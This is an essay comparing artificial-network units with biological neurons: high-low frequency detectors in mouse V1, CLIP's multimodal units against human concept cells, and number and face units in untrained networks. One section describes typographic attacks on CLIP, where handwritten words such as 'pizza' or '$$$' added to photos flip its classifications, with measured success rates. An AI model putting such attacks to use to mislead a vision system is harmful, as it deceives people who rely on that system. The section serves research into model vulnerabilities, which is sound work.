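| The twenty varied images | 75% (the twin predicted 85%) | the best image |
| The best image with random changes | 55% | the varied images |
| Photographs close to the best image | 63% | the varied images |
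| One texture across the whole receptive field | 31% | the varied images |
| A fixed pattern in one part and a texture in the other | 86% | the varied images |
| The best image without its fixed part | 74% | the best image |
| The best image without its variable part | 33% | the best image |

The randomly changed images and the photographs were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images, but they produced weaker responses. The neurons therefore do not simply respond to anything that resembles the best image. Some varied images could have failed completely without this being visible in the average, so in two mice Ding and colleagues repeated individual images twenty times each. About 18 per cent of these images fell significantly below the 85 per cent mark before correction for the number of tests. From this rate, they estimate that a typical varied image produced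 64 to 73 per cent of the best response.

Both parts of the receptive field matter, though the variable part seems to matter more. The loss from removing either part may be larger than the table shows, because some of the content meant to be removed was still visible.

### Fine textures and boundaries

The evidence for a resemblance to high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of 1,200 randomly selected neurons in six mice. In about 77 per cent of them, the variable part preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part, and about 5 per cent showed the opposite. Ding and colleagues applied the same procedure to 120 simulated simple and complex cells and found at most a marginal difference between the two parts, so the procedure alone is unlikely to have produced the preference.

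The group also tested the twin on pieces of bird photographs. A neuron's predicted response tended to rise with finer detail in the variable part and fall with finer detail in the fixed part. The correlations had the expected sign for 65 and 79 per cent of neurons respectively, but they were weak (medians 0.09 and −0.14).

They then replaced the bird and its background with stripes. A quarter of these images contained a single striped pattern with no boundary. In the rest, the bird's outline formed a boundary between two patterns that differed in frequency, orientation or both. For 99.1 per cent of the neurons, the image with the highest predicted response had a boundary.

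This number comes entirely from tests on the digital twin, and no mouse saw these images. Three of the four types of image were also designed to contain boundaries, so a neuron with a random favourite would have preferred a boundary about three times in four. A better comparison is with the simulated cells, most of which preferred a single pattern (83 per cent of simple cells and 75 per cent of complex cells). By that comparison, the twin does predict something unusual about the mouse neurons.

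However, the 99.1 per cent is mostly evidence about boundaries in general, rather than differences in frequency. The boundary in the favourite image was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2 per cent of neurons, in both frequency and orientation for 38.3 per cent, and in orientation alone for 21.6 per cent. The favourite therefore contained a difference in frequency for 77.5 per cent of neurons, compared with about 66 per cent if each of the three kinds of boundary had been equally likely to be the favourite. Frequency does matter more than orientation, as Ding and colleagues say.

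### How close is the match?

Most of the mouse neurons, like the fifteen units in InceptionV1, prefer a finer pattern on one side of the receptive field than on the other. In the test with stripes, the variable part of a neuron's receptive field tended to line up with the finer stripes rather than with the bird itself. The artificial units also respond to frequency rather than objects, which is why brushed metal or a watermark activates them.

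The mouse neurons are more selective than the units in InceptionV1, though. In InceptionV1, both groups of inputs respond to a range of patterns, provided that these are fine or coarse enough, so a unit should respond to many different coarse patterns. The typical mouse neuron responds best to one in particular. When Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's preferred texture on one side of the receptive field with textures made for other neurons, its response fell to 74 per cent. When they replaced the fixed pattern on the other side with pieces of random photographs, it fell to 55 per cent.

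The group also tried describing both parts of the receptive field as containing movable textures. This description seems closer to the artificial detectors, but it fit the mouse neurons less well. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues, reports that such images produced only 69 per cent of the response that the twin predicted for images with one fixed part.

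The preference is also more common in the mouse than in the artificial network. Schubert and colleagues found a small family of specialised units in one layer. In the mouse, more than three-quarters of the sampled neurons have the frequency preference, and neurons vary continuously in the range of images they tolerate rather than falling into separate clusters. "Cell type" is therefore probably the wrong term for what Ding and colleagues found. It looks more like a general tendency of neurons in this part of the brain, stronger in some than in others.

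There is also little evidence for comparing the mechanisms. Ding and colleagues studied wiring with MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's neurons with electron-microscope images of their connections. They identified 706 connected pairs of neurons, with 19 neurons on the sending side. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variety than the sender, and this difference was slightly larger than in pairs that came close to each other without connecting (0.16 against 0.14 on the group's index). This supports the old idea that the cortex builds up invariance in steps, but it does not show whether the mouse combines a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group as InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues hope that more complete wiring data will reveal how several inputs together shape a two-part receptive field.

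Researchers could fairly easily make the comparison more exact. They could run the procedure for varied images on the fifteen InceptionV1 units and see whether the coarse side stays fixed. They could also show mice the images that Schubert and colleagues drew, with the same range of angles and frequency ratios. Each test would apply one method to both systems, whereas the present comparison relies on descriptions that different groups wrote for different purposes.

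### Was it a prediction?

Nobody had made a definite prediction for the mouse study to confirm. Olah and colleagues had only passed on some neuroscientists' suggestion that high-low frequency detectors would be a good candidate. Schubert and colleagues wrote that frequency detection might "perhaps" be common in natural and artificial vision, but didn't name a species, a brain area or a proportion of neurons. If Ding and colleagues had found no such detectors in mice, hardly anyone would have counted it as a failed prediction.

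Ding and colleagues didn't present their work as a test either. They call the study exploratory, and they start by asking how to find invariances without choosing the stimuli in advance. The artificial detectors appear only in the Discussion. They say the synthesised images gave them the idea that the neurons detect differences in frequency, but it isn't clear when they first noticed the resemblance to the artificial detectors.

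An advantage of an unplanned match is that a group that isn't looking for a feature is less likely to choose stimuli that favour it. The disadvantage is that the group can afterwards compare its results with anything in the literature on artificial networks. Ding and colleagues make more than one such comparison, since they also liken the neurons that respond to a texture across their whole receptive field to units in artificial networks.

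High-low frequency detectors were one of only three features that Olah and colleagues presented as detailed examples, so there were few candidates to choose from. The likelihood ratio should be higher than for a look-alike found by searching hundreds of features, but lower than for a planned test with a stated criterion. The match falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

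Ding and colleagues became more cautious between the preprint and the published paper. In the abstract of the April 2025 preprint, they wrote that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, and that this suggests "universal visual representations" in biological and artificial systems. The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks. In the Discussion, they changed "striking resemblance" to "closely parallels" when comparing the property with the detectors. Both versions include the more modest statement that the preference "may be a common feature" of both kinds of system.

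In both the preprint and the published version, the Discussion supports the comparison by citing Schubert and colleagues and reports no new measurements of artificial units. The preprint's abstract could give the impression that the group had tested such units. The published wording fits the evidence better.

### Could the digital twin have created the pattern?

The digital twin and InceptionV1 are both convolutional networks trained using ImageNet photographs, though the twin learned from neurons' responses to them. If such networks readily develop high-low frequency detectors, the twin might use them to approximate neurons that do something else. The best images would then reflect the twin's features rather than the neurons', and the match with InceptionV1 would be between two artificial networks.

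The simulated cells are one answer to this worry. Ding and colleagues calculated how ideal simple and complex cells would respond to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, added noise, and trained a network of the same design on the results. The procedure recovered the right kind of image for each type of cell and did not give them the mouse neurons' preference for boundaries, so convolution and ImageNet are not enough to produce this preference. But simple and complex cells follow short formulas that a network can learn easily. The worry applies mainly to neurons that the twin predicts only moderately well, where the network's own biases can affect the results more.

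The group also retrained the twin from different starting weights, tried another model design, and synthesised the varied images by a different method. In each case, the new images for a neuron were much more similar to its original images than to those for other neurons. For the MICrONS data, they first trained a model on films. This model combined convolution with parts of a transformer and a memory for earlier frames. They then trained a convolutional network on its predictions. In three new mice, images from this network drove the neurons about as well as expected. These checks make it unlikely that one model's quirks explain the result, but they are less informative about biases that all the models share, and both approaches used convolution.

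Calcium imaging might also mix the signals of neighbouring neurons, making two neurons with different preferences look like one neuron with a two-part receptive field. To check this, the group recorded from six mice with electrodes, which pick up electrical activity directly. The electrodes yielded 364 signals from the same part of V1, some from a single neuron and others from several at once. According to the preprint, the single-neuron signals showed about as much two-part structure as the imaged neurons, with no sign that it depended on contamination from other cells. The mixed signals showed more, so mixing may exaggerate the structure, but single neurons have it too. These recordings don't settle the worry about convolution, because the group analysed them with the same kind of network, and the more accurate version reused layers trained on the imaging data.

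The recordings on the second day best answer Olah's concern that the content of these images might excite only the artificial neuron. The images came from the twin, but real neurons responded to them more strongly than to the control images. The neurons also responded less when the group removed or replaced either part of the pattern. These results answer the concern for the two main parts of the images.

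The paper's claims have different degrees of support. The two-part structure is fairly secure, because the group tested it on real neurons. The preference for a finer pattern in the variable part has indirect support. The twin produced images with this feature, and real neurons responded well to them, but the recordings did not include images that differed only in frequency. The 99.1 per cent preference for boundaries is still a prediction of the twin. Showing the striped images to mice would test it, and a negative result would considerably weaken the comparison with InceptionV1.

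Even the recordings can't show that the twin's predictions cover everything that excites these neurons. A quite different image might drive them just as strongly, but the group would never have tried it if the twin didn't predict that response. They searched 41 million pieces of photographs for other images with a strong predicted response, but those predictions also came from the twin.

### From mouse V1 to other networks

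The results come from one species and one layer of V1, using still greyscale images. Ding and colleagues note that primate V1 is organised differently in some important respects, and want the work repeated in primates. Whether a pattern counts as fine also depends on the animal. In the test with stripes, each pair of light and dark bands in the "high-frequency" patterns spanned about 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field. A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees, so most people would call these patterns coarse.

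Some evidence covers other species, but it concerns perception rather than single neurons. According to Ding and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people use differences in spatial frequency to tell an object from its background, and often see the finer region as the object. Mice can use texture for the same purpose. These findings make it plausible that spatial frequency is a useful clue for many animals, but an animal could use it without having neurons like the units in InceptionV1.

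The positions of the artificial units and the mouse cells in the visual system don't clearly match either. Mixed3a comes just before the layer with the curve detectors. That layer may correspond to V4, which is two areas after V1, or to an earlier area. Still, both results concern early vision, so they give little reason to expect matches for units that respond to whole objects.

InceptionV1 may have these detectors partly because photographers like to blur the background, and a network trained on such pictures can use the blur to find the subject. Mice don't grow up looking at photographs, so if their neurons have the same preference, the cause is more likely to be something about natural scenes, perhaps that objects and their surroundings often differ in texture. That would be a reason to expect similar features in networks trained on images without artistic blur, including footage from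 a robot's camera.

The match with mice adds little to what Schubert and colleagues had already shown about convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs by examining several of them. It is more relevant to networks of a different design, such as vision transformers, where it mainly supports the broad expectation that early layers will represent differences in spatial frequency. It gives much less reason to expect that these networks will have a family of separate units for this, or that the same circuit will produce them.

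## Are CLIP's concept neurons like the concept cells in human patients?

The curve and frequency detectors sit in the early layers of a network and respond to simple patterns. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI described units near the end of CLIP that respond to a particular person or character, whether the image is a photograph, a drawing or the written name. They compared these units with concept cells in the human brain. If the comparison holds, universality might cover abstract ideas as well as edges and textures.

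### Recording from patients with epilepsy

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures start. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used such electrodes to record from eight patients. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in long-term memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Doctors chose the positions for medical reasons alone.

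In earlier recordings the group had noticed a neuron that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton. To look for such neurons systematically, they ran two kinds of session. In the first, a patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after interviewing the patient. The group quickly identified which pictures had produced a response, and soon afterwards showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. This second set had about 89 pictures of about 14 people or things, and each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

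The electrodes picked up 993 signals in these second sessions. Of these, 343 came from single neurons, and 650 each combined several neurons that the group could not separate. A signal counted as responding to a picture if it rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level and included at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

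The researchers also defined "invariant" exactly. For each person or thing, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen picture of it would produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture of anything else. This score is about 0.5 for a neuron with no preference and 1 for a perfectly selective one. They then did the same for 99 random sets of pictures, and called a signal invariant if the pictures of a person or thing scored higher than all 99 sets. Of the 132 signals, 51 met this definition, 38 of them for a person. An invariant neuron can still respond to other things, and eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals or objects.

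One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. A third signal, from several neurons, responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. This signal may therefore have depended on which building the patient thought the picture showed, but it may also have depended on appearance, since two buildings that someone confuses presumably look alike.

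The group showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 signals responded to a person or thing and to its name but to no other name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports more recent recordings in which 86 of 314 signals (27 per cent) did so. But that sample included only signals that had responded to exactly one picture, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

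### How many things does one cell respond to?

A neuron that doesn't respond to 80 pictures might still respond to many things the patient wasn't shown. Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought this likely because they had found pictures that triggered responses within a half-hour session, which would be very unlikely if each neuron responded to only one thing.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, put numbers on this argument. Let *a* be the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which a given neuron responds. If the neuron is tested with S unrelated things, the probability that it responds to exactly k of them is

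C(S, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)^(S − k),

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of S. One neuron's record says little about *a*. If every value is equally likely beforehand, then after a neuron has responded to one thing in 100 there is still a 5 per cent chance that *a* is above 4.6 per cent. For someone who recognises 10,000 things, that would be more than 460 of them.

Pooling many neurons narrows the likely range of *a*. From 1,425 signals in 11 patients, Waydo and colleagues concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent, and their average estimate was 0.54 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Each thing would activate about five million neurons in the region.

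If such a neuron responded at all in an experiment, it would usually seem to be specific to one thing. With *a* at 0.54 per cent and 88 unrelated things tested, it has a 62 per cent chance of responding to none of them, a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8 per cent chance of responding to more. Nearly four in five of the neurons that responded would therefore respond to only one thing.

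The estimate is rough. It implies that about 16 of the 42 signals in a typical session should respond to something, but on average only eight did. Some of the neurons may have a different function, and when Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive ones, the estimate rose to 0.9 per cent. Other errors could make the estimate too high. The patients mostly saw familiar people and places, which may produce more responses than unfamiliar ones, and the electrodes miss neurons that stay silent. It is also possible that the neurons signal how recent or familiar something is, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the patient's memory is currently tracking.

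### Units for Spider-Man and Donald Trump

CLIP consists of a network for images and a network for text. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet with their captions. According to Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, the task was to predict which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged with an image. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, x_image or x_text, and the score for a pair is roughly

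(x_imageᵀ W x_text) / (|x_image| · |x_text|),

where W is a table of learned weights. To classify a photograph, a user types in some possible labels and picks the one with the highest score.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the last convolutional layer of the image network. For each unit, they looked at feature visualisations, the photographs that excited it most, and the English words that excited it most when written out as images. They chose a label after viewing hundreds of these stimuli. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76 per cent to be interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and they could not yet make sense of the other 6 per cent. Because the sample is small, the share of interpretable units in the whole layer could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The 76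 per cent figure counts units that seemed to deserve a label, and doesn't measure how well each unit's responses fit its label.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measures how well a few of CLIP's units match their labels. For the unit labelled "Donald Trump", the researchers collected about 650 images that excited or inhibited it to different degrees, and a person sorted them into categories without knowing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Over 90 per cent of the images that excited the unit by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to Trump's colleagues, such as Mike Pence. This test couldn't be done with a patient, because finding enough images that produced extreme responses meant checking the unit's response to millions of images.

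The unit that Goh and colleagues compare with the Halle Berry neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and the written word "spider". It also responds to spiders, so it groups the character with the animal he is named after. The Halle Berry neuron, by contrast, responded to her even when she was dressed as Catwoman, but not to other women in that role. However, the patient saw fewer than a hundred pictures, so we don't know whether the neuron would also have responded to things related to her only by name, such as berries.

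The resemblance is closer for associations. Goh and colleagues report a Barack Obama unit that responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a unit for the television series *Friends* that responds to Jennifer Aniston. The patient's neuron that responded to Aniston seems to have been similar, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* says it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her *Friends* co-star. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 follow-up in which a neuron for Oprah Winfrey responded a little to Whoopi Goldberg.

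Nobody predicted the resemblance. According to the contribution notes by Goh and colleagues, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man unit while looking at the images that excite each unit, and Nick Cammarata drew the connection with the brain. In a layer with thousands of units, there are many chances to find a celebrity who resembles one in the neuroscience literature, so pairing the Trump unit with the Bill Clinton neuron adds very little evidence. It is better evidence that single units respond to photographs, drawings and names alike, since not every image network has units that do this. For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a face unit in InceptionV1 that hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text.

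### What the cells and the units are for

CLIP's image network processes a written name as an image, whereas human concept cells combine information from different senses. For example, the Oprah Winfrey neuron also responded to her spoken name, and *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

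Concept cells also respond late. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that they respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and that cells in the parahippocampal region respond 50 to 100 milliseconds earlier. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, interpret such differences as a sign that the medial temporal lobe works in stages. CLIP's units are also late in that they are near the end of a series of layers, but layers can't be converted into milliseconds.

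A patient's task can change which pictures a concept cell responds to. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the cells responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else when the patient had to compare it with the cell's preferred concept. Other kinds of context may not matter. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found that context did not alter the responses in their recordings. CLIP's image network has no task that could vary in this way, and it processes an image without access to the text, so the same image always produces the same activity.

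Many neuroscientists think that concept cells are mainly for memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, call the representations in these cells the building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. They think general knowledge, by contrast, depends on more distributed representations in the neocortex. CLIP keeps no record of the images a user shows it. Its units contain general knowledge, such as who appears in *Friends*, so on this view their natural counterpart would be in the neocortex and might not be single cells.

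Goh and colleagues open with a quotation about the 2005 discovery. The speaker, whom they identify as Quian Quiroga, describes the transformation of visual shapes into "conceptual information". In New Scientist's *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell*, where the quotation first appeared, the speaker goes on to say that recognising something familiar isn't enough, and that connecting it with memory is what matters. Goh and colleagues give the full quotation in a note and say they cut the part about memory because it was less relevant. That is fair if one only wants to compare responses, but the omitted part describes the largest difference between the two systems.

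There is better evidence about what CLIP's units cause than about what concept cells cause. Goh and colleagues built a simple classifier that used about three units for each of ImageNet's categories, and its top five guesses included the right answer for 56.4 per cent of images. When they showed CLIP a blank image and artificially raised the activity of the unit most closely linked to an emotion, the score for the word for that emotion went up. Quian Quiroga and colleagues only recorded neurons, so they could not show what the responses cause. They point out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally, so the cells are probably not a step in ordinary visual perception, whereas CLIP's units are a step in classifying an image.

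### Typographic attacks

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was using text to classify images and suggested that a misleading word might fool it. This kind of typographic attack needs only a pen and paper. Goh and colleagues added the word "pizza" in eight places to a photograph that CLIP had classified as "Chihuahua". CLIP then gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7 per cent.

They tested how often this works by adding words to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight positions. The word "trash" changed the classification to "waste container" in 95.4 per cent of cases. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2 per cent, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" in 36.4 per cent. The words altered only 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels.

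The researchers thought of the piggy-bank attack because they had seen a unit that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". The attack's success suggests that they had understood something the network uses. This isn't proof, because added text affects many units at once, and they found other attacks just by trying the names of ImageNet categories.

Written words can interfere with human perception too. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task and found a very high error rate, which they attribute partly to CLIP's inability to take more time over harder cases. But a label doesn't make people mistake a Chihuahua for a pizza. A cell that responds equally to a thing and its name doesn't distinguish between them, so other neurons must. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*,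 Rey, Gori and colleagues argue for this kind of division of labour, in which the medial temporal lobe mostly leaves out sensory detail and the neocortex supplies it. In CLIP, the classification depends on a layer where words and pictures are already largely merged, although some units there still respond to spelling.

CLIP's units resemble the human cells in responding to both pictures and names, and the attack exploits this property. But CLIP does not handle names as people do, and predicting otherwise from the human cells would have been a mistake.

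### How the comparison was received

OpenAI announced the discovery in stronger terms than the paper used. It described a "remarkable resemblance" between the Spider-Man unit and the Halle Berry neuron, and a clue that abstraction is a "common mechanism" of artificial and natural vision. In the paper, Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units, and preferred to think of each unit as representing a topic. Kahn, reporting for Fortune, wrote that the 2005 study had found possible "grandmother" neurons, each of which responds to one very specific image or concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had explicitly declined to draw that conclusion, and Goh and colleagues also rejected the term "grandmother" neurons for their units.

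Leila Reddy, a co-author of the 2005 study, later helped to test the comparison. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIP's units as "similar concept cells" and compares how well various networks explain activity in the human hippocampus. Networks trained on both images and text did better than those trained on only one, which supports a link between CLIP and the relevant part of the brain. But the group used fMRI, a type of brain scan that measures the combined activity of many thousands of neurons at each point, so the result can't show that any single unit has a counterpart in a single cell.

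### Would other networks have such units?

While explaining universality in his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah mentioned the new units as something "previously only seen in humans". Goh and colleagues provide more direct evidence about which units recur, from the four CLIP models they examined. Trump was the only person for whom they found a unit in every model. All four models had a unit for Australia, but apparently not all had one for the United Kingdom, which some seem to include in a unit for Europe. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well. So the same kind of unit recurs across the models, but which particular units appear depends on the data and on chance.

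Single units also cover only part of what CLIP represents. It represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco unit. Such information may be spread across many units, perhaps through superposition. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Ghiasi and colleagues, who also found abstract features in CLIP, including features for death and for music that respond to visually dissimilar images.

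The best argument for expecting concept neurons elsewhere is that brains and CLIP may have learned them in a similar way. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that a concept cell responds to different pictures and words because the patient has seen them associated with the same person. CLIP is trained to associate pictures with words. Goh and colleagues add that CLIP's text network would learn abstract topics anyway, so its image network has to develop visual versions to match. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its explanation.

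Even if both are right, the two systems could form the associations by different means. Some of CLIP's units seem to depend on spelling, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, but if spelling does connect these concepts, then "responds to a thing and its name" could describe both systems even though CLIP uses a process that may have no equivalent in the hippocampus. The typographic attacks show that such differences can matter in practice.

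A new network's training data is probably a better guide than the brain to whether the network will link pictures with names. Training a model to match photographs with human captions encourages that link, as it did in CLIP, but training on photographs without any text does not.

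## How often do brain-like units appear in networks that have learned nothing?

The matches so far all involve trained networks. To test whether training gave their units brain-like selectivity, one can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, called an untrained control. Researchers who did this for units that seem to respond to numbers found at least as many without training as with it.

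Such results raise the possibility of apophenia, seeing a meaningful pattern in noise, such as a face in a cloud. A layer can contain tens of thousands of units, so some will resemble almost any given neuron by chance. A unit may also fit several labels. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that the area and density of dots usually vary with their number, so a unit that responds more strongly to pictures with more dots might be sensitive to any of the three. The person who chooses the label also often knows the neuroscience, and someone who has read about number neurons will probably try "number" first.

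### Number units

Monkeys, crows and people have neurons that each respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network trained only to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They showed it 336 pictures of dots, seven for each combination of sixteen numbers (from 1 to 30) and three styles. The dots in the first style had random spacing and roughly equal sizes. The second kept their total area and density constant, and the third varied their shapes while keeping the outline of the whole group constant.

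The researchers then used analysis of variance, which tests whether responses differ between groups of pictures by more than the variation within each group would explain. They called a unit number-selective if

p(number) < 0.01, p(style) > 0.01 and p(interaction) > 0.01.

The last condition means that the effect of number does not detectably depend on the style. In the final convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6 per cent) met all three conditions.

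Nasr and colleagues compared these units with neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which researchers had selected by a similar test. Each unit or neuron responded most strongly to one number, and its response fell gradually for numbers further away. Many units responded most to small numbers, and those that responded most to large numbers were less precise. The group also trained a small second network to detect from the selected units' responses whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right for 81 per cent of new pairs, which is similar to monkeys' performance, while guessing would be right for 50 per cent.

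A group at KAIST, a South Korean university, then found number units in an untrained network. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, took a trained AlexNet and randomly rearranged the weights in each convolutional layer. This kept the weight values but destroyed any pattern that training had given them. The full study by Kim and colleagues followed in 2021, and KAIST presented it as a sign that innate abilities can emerge from the wiring of a layered network alone. A unit in a random network could respond most strongly to a particular number if it adds an input that grows with the number of dots to one that shrinks, because the sum can be highest at an intermediate number.

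Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the network of Nasr and colleagues random weights and repeated the test with the same pictures. In this untrained network, 12.8 per cent of the units passed, more than in the trained one, and their average responses also resembled those of the monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu then retested the trained network with more pictures. The share of number units fell to about 2 per cent with 20 pictures per combination instead of seven, and to zero with 80. They concluded that the original study had used too few pictures for so many units, and that the number units did not exist.

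The first result is damaging because it shows that these units can appear without training on objects. The second result needs a different explanation from the one Zhang and Wu give. If the responses were pure noise, about 1 per cent of units, or roughly 370, would pass the test however many pictures the researchers used. Noise therefore explains neither the original share, which is ten times higher, nor the share of zero. A more likely cause is the requirement that style have no significant effect. A weak effect of style is hard to detect with seven pictures per combination, so the unit passes, but the same effect becomes significant with 80 pictures, and the unit fails. The units probably respond to number but also to the size, shape or spacing of the dots, so "number detector" is too simple a label.

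The test can find units that are insensitive to style when a network has them. Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to name the number of dots, and 68.4 per cent of its units passed the test. About 60 per cent still passed with 100 pictures per combination. Even this network had not learned a very general sense of number. Its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent when the sizes of the dots varied 50 per cent more than in training.

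The way researchers draw the response curves also makes the resemblance to monkey neurons less impressive. They group the units by preferred number and then average the same responses that determined the preference, so every curve has to peak at its group's preferred number. This method doesn't guarantee a gradual decline on either side of the peak, but almost any unit that responds to the general appearance of the pictures would show one, because a picture of ten dots looks a lot like a picture of eight.

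### Face units

Several members of the KAIST group also looked for face-selective units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (p < 0.001, without correction for the number of units). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer met this criterion, or about 0.6 per cent. About 22 would be expected to meet it if responses were unrelated to the categories. The share was only 0.008 per cent in the first layer, so stacking random layers seems to matter.

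Baek and colleagues checked their units more thoroughly than Nasr and colleagues did. The units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so they weren't just detecting eyes or patches of skin. They also preferred faces in four sets of pictures that the group had not used to select them, so they were unlikely to have passed the first test by luck. On average, they were about as selective as 158 neurons from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, although one of two statistical tests found a difference between the distributions.

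These checks make noise an unlikely explanation, but the units may still have little to do with faces in particular. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other categories, such as flowers. A unit with random weights responds to some arbitrary arrangement of light and dark that is sometimes more common in one category than in the others, so the researchers would probably have found units selective for teapots if they had included them.

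Random units also seem to be poor at recognising people and their expressions. *Challenging the Classical View* trained a simple classifier on an untrained network's activity, using two views of each face, and tested it on a third. The classifier identified the expression 16 or 17 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, and the person 6 to 14 per cent of the time. The network was different from Baek and colleagues' and the task was harder, so the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that their units fall well short of the brain's face system.

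The evidence from animals is mixed. Baek and colleagues cite studies in which infant primates preferred to look at face-like objects, and others that found face areas in adults blind from birth. They also cite a study in which monkeys raised without seeing faces failed to develop normal face areas. Random wiring may therefore provide a starting point in the brain, but experience seems necessary to develop the neurons that researchers record in adults.

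### Empty resemblance or innate feature?

These results can be read in two ways. The resemblance to the brain may be meaningless, because if a network that has learned nothing passes the test, passing it can't show what a trained network has learned. Or the architecture alone may produce a real feature, which would then be even more general than one that depends on training. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* takes the second view, and treats the number units in both trained and untrained networks as evidence that the number sense comes from mechanisms inherent to the visual system.

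On either reading, the match is poor evidence that training leads different networks to the same feature, because the match is about as likely without training. On the second reading, we could still predict that other networks with the same architecture will have number units, whatever their training data, but we would have no reason to expect them in a transformer.

An experiment could test whether the resemblance is empty or the architecture produces real number units. Researchers would first select units using many pictures of dots, requiring the effect of number to be much larger than the effect of style, not just the effect of style to be undetectable. They would then show the network a different kind of picture, such as photographs of fruit on a table, and check whether each unit still preferred the same number. Next, they would train a small network to judge numbers from the whole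 layer, delete the selected units, and compare the damage with that from deleting equally many random units. If the resemblance is empty, the preferences should change with the kind of picture, and deleting the selected units should do no more damage than deleting random ones. If the architecture produces real number units, the preferences should hold, and deleting the units should harm judgements of number more than other abilities. The experiment would need to include untrained networks of several designs, since a feature that comes from convolution should be rarer in networks without it.

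Researchers could also follow the same units through training to test whether learning builds on the preferences that random wiring produces. If it does, units that initially prefer four dots would tend to keep that preference.

*Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports part of such a comparison. In photographs of real scenes, groups of units in a trained AlexNet represented number in a way that those in an untrained one did not, even though the trained network had not been taught to count. The study suggests that this ability comes from learning to separate objects from their background. That would explain why networks need no training to represent the number of dots on a plain background. Both readings may therefore be partly right, for different kinds of picture.

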